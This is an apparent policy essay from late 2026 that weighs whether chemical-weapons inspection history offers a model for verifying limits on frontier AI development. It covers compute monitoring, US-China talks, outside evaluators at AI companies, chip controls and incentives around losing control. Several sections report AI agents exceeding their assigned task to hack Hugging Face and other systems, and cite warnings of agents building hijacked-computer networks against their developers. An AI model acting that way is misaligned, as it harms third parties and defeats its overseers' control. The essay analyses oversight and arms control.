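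Fewer visits would be needed if inspectors could verify remotely what chips were doing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good versions of such chips would take two to five years to develop, and found no significant progress in the year after the estimate appeared. Replacing or refitting existing chips would take longer. Inspection methods also need work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scale of AI audits whose top level includes short-notice visits, tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The scale's developers consider that level not yet feasible.

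These proposals also have less evidence behind them than Britain had when it signed the chemical treaty. Scher and Thiergart drew on existing research and conversations with experts, and Baker and colleagues on the literature, 18 interviews and their own analysis. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to defeat the verification equipment. Practice inspections at working data centres would show how much a visit reveals and how long it takes. Simulating violations at some of those centres, which the hosts of Britain's practice inspections did not try, would also show how often inspectors miss one.

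Better tests would still leave some doubt, and governments would have to decide how much to accept. An article on the security website War on the Rocks compares this decision with the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides argued about how many inspections to allow. The numbers they proposed were political judgements about how much uncertainty each side could tolerate. They failed to agree, and the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

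## Which of the conditions hold for frontier AI

The strongest states accepted chemical inspections when gas was losing its military value and the rules protected their other secrets. Frontier AI is gaining military value, and the United States and China have not agreed on what a treaty would ban. But AI companies have begun to admit outsiders. The incidents of 2026 also gave governments a reason for restraint that played little part in the chemical talks, because a developer that cannot control its model endangers its own country too.

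### Military value

Unlike gas around 1990, AI is becoming more useful as a weapon, most visibly in attacks on computer systems. Two sets of tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, show that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) can now find and exploit flaws in real software, according to Dawn Song, a researcher who tests AI systems. She warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies, that without safeguards this could enable large-scale cyberattacks. Developers may gain from making their products look powerful, but Song was supporting a call for ways to slow AI down.

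Officials talk about AI as a contest to win. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research group, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies.

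Under Coe and Vaynman's condition for a stable deal, monitors must catch more cheating as the weapon becomes more valuable. With the same invented values as before, they had to catch one attempt in three when the weapon was worth 50 to the cheat. If it is worth 100, they must catch eight in nine, and above 110 no inspection is good enough. At 120, for example, an attempt with a one-in-ten chance of success gains 12 on average, or 11 after its cost of 1. That exceeds the loss of 10 even if monitors catch every attempt that has not yet succeeded.

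Trump and Xi agreed on one military limit when they met in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they wanted a human involved in any major military decision, regardless of competition between the two countries. VOA notes that none of the written statements from the talks included the agreement. The agreement resembles the 1925 protocol on gas, which outlawed first use but left states free to build stockpiles. Inspectors would also find it very hard to check, because an officer's approval looks the same in a log whether the officer weighed the decision or just accepted the machine's recommendation.

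### Washington and Beijing

Shevardnadze accepted mandatory chemical inspections while the Soviet Union and the United States were still armed rivals, so the US-Chinese rivalry does not rule out a deal. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The September meeting produced plans for an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and for a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.

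On 11 November Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Five days later the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and the Shenzhen summit ended without a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. But Xi called for the two countries to keep AI always under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

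These steps fall well short of what Washington and Moscow did between 1989 and 1991, when they told each other how much chemical agent they held and sent teams to visit each other's sites. They also depend heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", and Trump has two years left in office. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The change in Soviet policy depended on Gorbachev too, but by the time he fell from power, negotiators had nearly finished a treaty that could outlast him.

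Beijing also has grounds to complain, as Tass did about the American plan in 1984, that the terms are unequal. Amodei, the most prominent American advocate of slowing down, insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He supports limits on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Global Times, quoted in Alberto's commentary *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask why China should open its data centres to enforce a limit that keeps it in second place. The chemical treaty met the Soviet objection by covering private American plants and requiring both countries to destroy all their chemical weapons.

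### The companies

American chemical manufacturers lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention, while American drug makers were wary of the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. AI companies fall somewhere in between. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They wanted government action because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. However, they signed as individuals, whereas the Chemical Manufacturers Association spoke for most of its industry.

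In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed his company to a call for slower improvement in what AI models can do, so that work on preventing harm has time to catch up. His plan starts with outside evaluators who have the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards, and governments would later seek an agreement that includes China. Alberto reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

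Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a similar warning in an essay published in November. VOA reported that he wrote it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He also wrote that researchers would have to depart from the "default path" if they wanted AI to give people more autonomy.

The pledges to admit evaluators have had real but uneven results. In October Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators are to see the confidential material and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks, much as chemical inspectors report on a site without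 publishing its secrets.

OpenAI started embedded assessments with four outside groups in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols for on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. One of the groups, Apollo Research, is placing six people inside the company for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is more than thirty times as long as the 84 hours a chemical inspection team gets. Another group, Transluce, will have a team there for six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

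Several researchers say the pilot falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

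Apollo's terms resemble managed access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on the blog thezvi. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. An inspected state faces similar pressure to cooperate, because the chemical inspectors' report records how much access it gave. Unlike an inspected state, though, OpenAI chose the groups it signed agreements with.

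The first large product of such access was a November report in which METR said Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The report shows that an outside group can publish a conclusion unwelcome to the company it reviews. It does not show that Anthropic broke its word, because the review began before the embedded scheme and Amodei called for a slowdown while it was under way. Anthropic redacted the causes of the speed-up. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

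AI companies also have more to lose than chemical manufacturers did. A ban on nerve gas cost the chemical industry almost no sales, whereas a limit on frontier models would restrict what AI companies sell. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and is winning the race it wants to slow. He thinks the industry should not be trusted to regulate itself. A common limit on the pace of development might even help the leading company by making it harder for others to catch up, so the leader's support is weak evidence that the others would accept one.

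The White House accord of September 2026 commits six companies, including Meta, to internal controls and outside audits. It is voluntary and carries no legal penalty, although the law firm Arnold & Porter thinks such promises can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct (*What's In A Name?*, 2026). At a meeting in December the companies set dates for these steps, including 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards. They only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

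None of this obliges a company to admit an inspector sent by a foreign government. The chemical industry had agreed to such inspections by 1991, after years of helping to write the rules. AI companies are still learning what burdens access places on them, and so far they can stop granting it whenever they like.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI and other companies then disclosed similar incidents, including the hacking of an Australian government website. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

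The attack changed what companies were willing to do. Amodei cited it as one of two reasons for writing his essay, and Altman promised embedded evaluators after its details came out. The Gulf War similarly led President Bush to drop his plan for a reserve of chemical weapons and ask for a treaty within a year.

But Bush was finishing a treaty whose main parts already existed. Delegations in Geneva had been working on a text since before 1984, and the war hurried them towards an agreement. After the attack on Hugging Face, governments had no draft treaty under negotiation, so the pressure led to company pledges and a voluntary accord. Researchers have written a draft treaty, but no government has adopted it.

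The two cases also differ in who was to blame. Iraq had used the gas that made a ban urgent, and neither superpower had to accept responsibility for it. American companies built the agents behind this year's best-known AI incidents. A government whose companies caused an accident has some reason to play it down, and its rival has some reason to treat it as proof that only that country needs inspecting.

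A worse incident might push governments further. Amodei warned that within six to 12 months of his essay, between March and September 2027, powerful agents acting against their developers' wishes could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Liao expects deadly mistakes with military AI to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Neither predicts that such an event would lead to inspections, and the Gulf War did not settle the dispute over access.

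### Chips as a penalty

The chemical treaty put pressure on non-members by barring members from trading the more dangerous chemicals with them. Chips look like a natural substitute for AI, because few companies can make the best ones and developers everywhere want them. The United States already limits China to chips no more advanced than Nvidia's H200, and requires a licence for those, according to AsiaOne. Since November it has also required licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though US-based companies are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips abroad.

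Countries could escape the chemical trade bans by joining the treaty, but no agreement would yet free China from the chip controls, which are meant to keep it behind. To use the controls as an incentive for inspections, Washington would have to offer better chips in return, and so give up part of the lead that Bessent calls America's best defence. Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, but he did not ask for inspections in exchange.

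China may also want the chips less than Washington supposes. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200 and attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind. China can retaliate in a way that states outside the Chemical Weapons Convention could not, by withholding critical minerals such as gallium, germanium and antimony. It has only suspended its ban on exporting them to the United States.

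The offer makes more sense for smaller countries. Malaysia or Brazil could accept regular counts of chips at its data centres in return for guaranteed licences, and inspectors would gain experience at sites where the military stakes are lower. The scheme would also strengthen the deal in Coe and Vaynman's terms, because a country that cheated would lose its chip supply along with everything else. If this raised the loss from 10 to 20, monitors would need to catch only half of all attempts to cheat when the prize is worth 120. With a loss of 10, no inspection was good enough at that value.

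### What a treaty would ban

Negotiators in Geneva knew what they wanted to ban because sarin and mustard gas have fixed formulas, and people had a horror of them long before anyone wrote the treaty's three schedules. AI has no fixed definition and no comparable history of public horror. President Trump's executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and for now the two terms mean the same in American law. The order gave the President's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, according to Arnold & Porter, but only Congress can adopt it. The administration's term for the most dangerous imaginable system therefore also covers everyday software.

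Public feeling is no clearer. Trump calls AI "almost completely good" and says that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants a ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than today's systems. A taboo may be hard to build around a tool that people use at work. Price traced the taboo on gas partly to pictures of its victims and to a long period in which armies did not use it, but neither exists for an AI system that nobody has built yet.

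The chemical treaty's general rule, that a chemical's purpose determines whether it is a weapon, does not carry over easily to AI. Delivery records can show whether a phosgene plant supplies a plastics factory or an army, but one AI model can write software for a bank and attack that bank the same day. Negotiators could instead copy the treaty's schedules, which list specific chemicals, by listing training runs above a set amount of computation. Inspectors can check such a limit without agreeing on what intelligence is. Like the treaty's tonnage thresholds, a computation limit would not itself provoke moral horror.

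"Human control" may be a better starting point for a norm, because Trump and Xi have both endorsed it. So far the two sides seem to mean different things by it. Bessent spoke of officers deciding on major operations, while Xi's statement covered AI in general. The shared phrase could become a duty not to build systems that their developers cannot control, if testers found a reliable way to identify them.

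### The case against the analogy

The countries with the strongest armies had largely stopped wanting chemical weapons when they agreed to give them up, but an agreement on frontier AI would require them to limit something they see as the basis of future power and wealth. According to Alberto, Trump responded to Amodei's proposal by saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

Even if states were willing, inspections would be harder to carry out for frontier AI than for chemical weapons. When a British team looked for gas at a nuclear weapons site, the hosts could cover the nuclear secrets and still show that there was no gas. An inspector at an AI company would be looking for evidence about the most advanced models, which are also what the owner most wants to hide. Inspections for biological weapons faced the same problem in vaccine plants, and the United States rejected them. A limit on AI would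 also have to hold as methods improved every year, whereas governments had to remove a fixed stock of chemical shells only once.

If this argument is right, the end of the chemical arms race is a poor guide to AI, and the failed biological protocol is a better one. That is largely true if AI and chemical weapons are compared by military value. But a weapon's usefulness is only one reason to keep it, and the argument assumes that the owner can use it.

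### The danger to the owner

The agents that attacked Hugging Face went beyond their assigned task, according to The Indian Express. Amodei argued that a more capable system behaving the same way could do far more damage. Unlike a nerve gas shell, an AI model can act in ways its owner did not intend, so a state that cannot control its model may not benefit from building it first.

The same invented units can show the effect on the bargain. Suppose a state gains 120 from a secretly built model if it can control the model and loses 160 if it cannot.

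| Chance of losing control | Average worth to the cheat | Share of attempts monitors must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | No share is enough |
| 10% | 92 | 80% |
| 25% | 50 | 33% |
| 40% | 8 | None, since an attempt isn't worth its cost |

A government that fears its own models can therefore accept weaker inspections even though the technology would be enormously valuable if it worked, so restraint does not require AI to become obsolete, as old gas shells did. The table also shows that inspections matter most when a government is unsure whether it could control its models and its leader might be tempted to gamble. A government sure of its control will cheat regardless of inspections, and one sure of disaster will refrain without them.

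States would also have a reason to want inspectors in each other's data centres, because even a state that did not intend to cheat would suffer if a rival lost control of a model that spread through the world's computers. The United States had a similar reason in 1992, when it agreed to open its own sites under the chemical treaty partly to see other countries disarm.

The reply works only if leaders believe it. The table depends on how likely a president or party leader thinks losing control is, and both governments act as if the chance is small. Engineers at each company may be confident that their own model is safe and that only the competitor's is dangerous, which would make each side keen to inspect and reluctant to be inspected. Amodei (2026) himself argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model and whether they hold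 it back when something looks wrong. A careful government could conclude from this that it should keep racing while taking care.

The incidents so far do not settle the matter. Hugging Face suffered the attack, while OpenAI's losses were mostly lawsuits, bad publicity and the cost of new safeguards. This supports making developers liable for the damage they cause others, but it is less likely to persuade a state that its own model would turn against it. The argument from shared danger is sound, but the evidence from 2026 suggests it has influenced companies more than governments.

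### What governments could create

Governments can influence some of the conditions a good deal and others not at all. The table gives a judgement on each as of December 2026. In the chemical case, limits on access and a real loss from refusing both seemed necessary for a state with secrets to protect to join freely.

| Condition | Frontier AI, December 2026 | What governments could do |
|---|---|---|
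| Falling military value | Fails | Very little, though better defences against AI attacks would reduce the gain from cheating |
| Rules to protect secrets | Partly, inside two companies | Test them with rival teams at working data centres |
| A real loss from refusing | Fails, since no treaty exists to lose | Offer a limit on the rival's models, and chips to smaller states that join |
| Easing rivalry | Partly | Get the warning channel working before a crisis |
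| Industry consent | Partly | Give outside evaluators a legal right of access |
| A shock | Partly | Have a draft treaty ready before the next one |
| Stigma and a definition | Fails | Agree on a limit for training runs and a meaning for "human control" |
| Fear of one's own weapon | Among some developers, hardly among governments | Share the results of loss-of-control tests |

Practice inspections would help with several of these. The United States and China could start from the exchange of model-testing methods that Bessent expects. Each government could first run exercises at one of its own data centres, as Britain did at its nuclear sites, and then tell the other what it had learned without naming the site. Later exercises could be joint, like the two Britain held with Germany.

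Some of the exercises would need to include a hidden training run for the inspectors to find. Afterwards, the organisers could ask the inspectors to write down everything they remembered about the host's models. Companies would learn more about the risk of exposing their secrets from those notes than from any promise in a treaty.

Showing that inspectors can reliably find a hidden run would take years. If they found it in ten exercises out of ten, they might still be missing as many as one in four, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Thirty successes out of thirty would lower that to about one in ten. At Britain's pace of six practice inspections in two years, thirty would take a decade, so several governments would have to share the work and start before they had agreed on a treaty.
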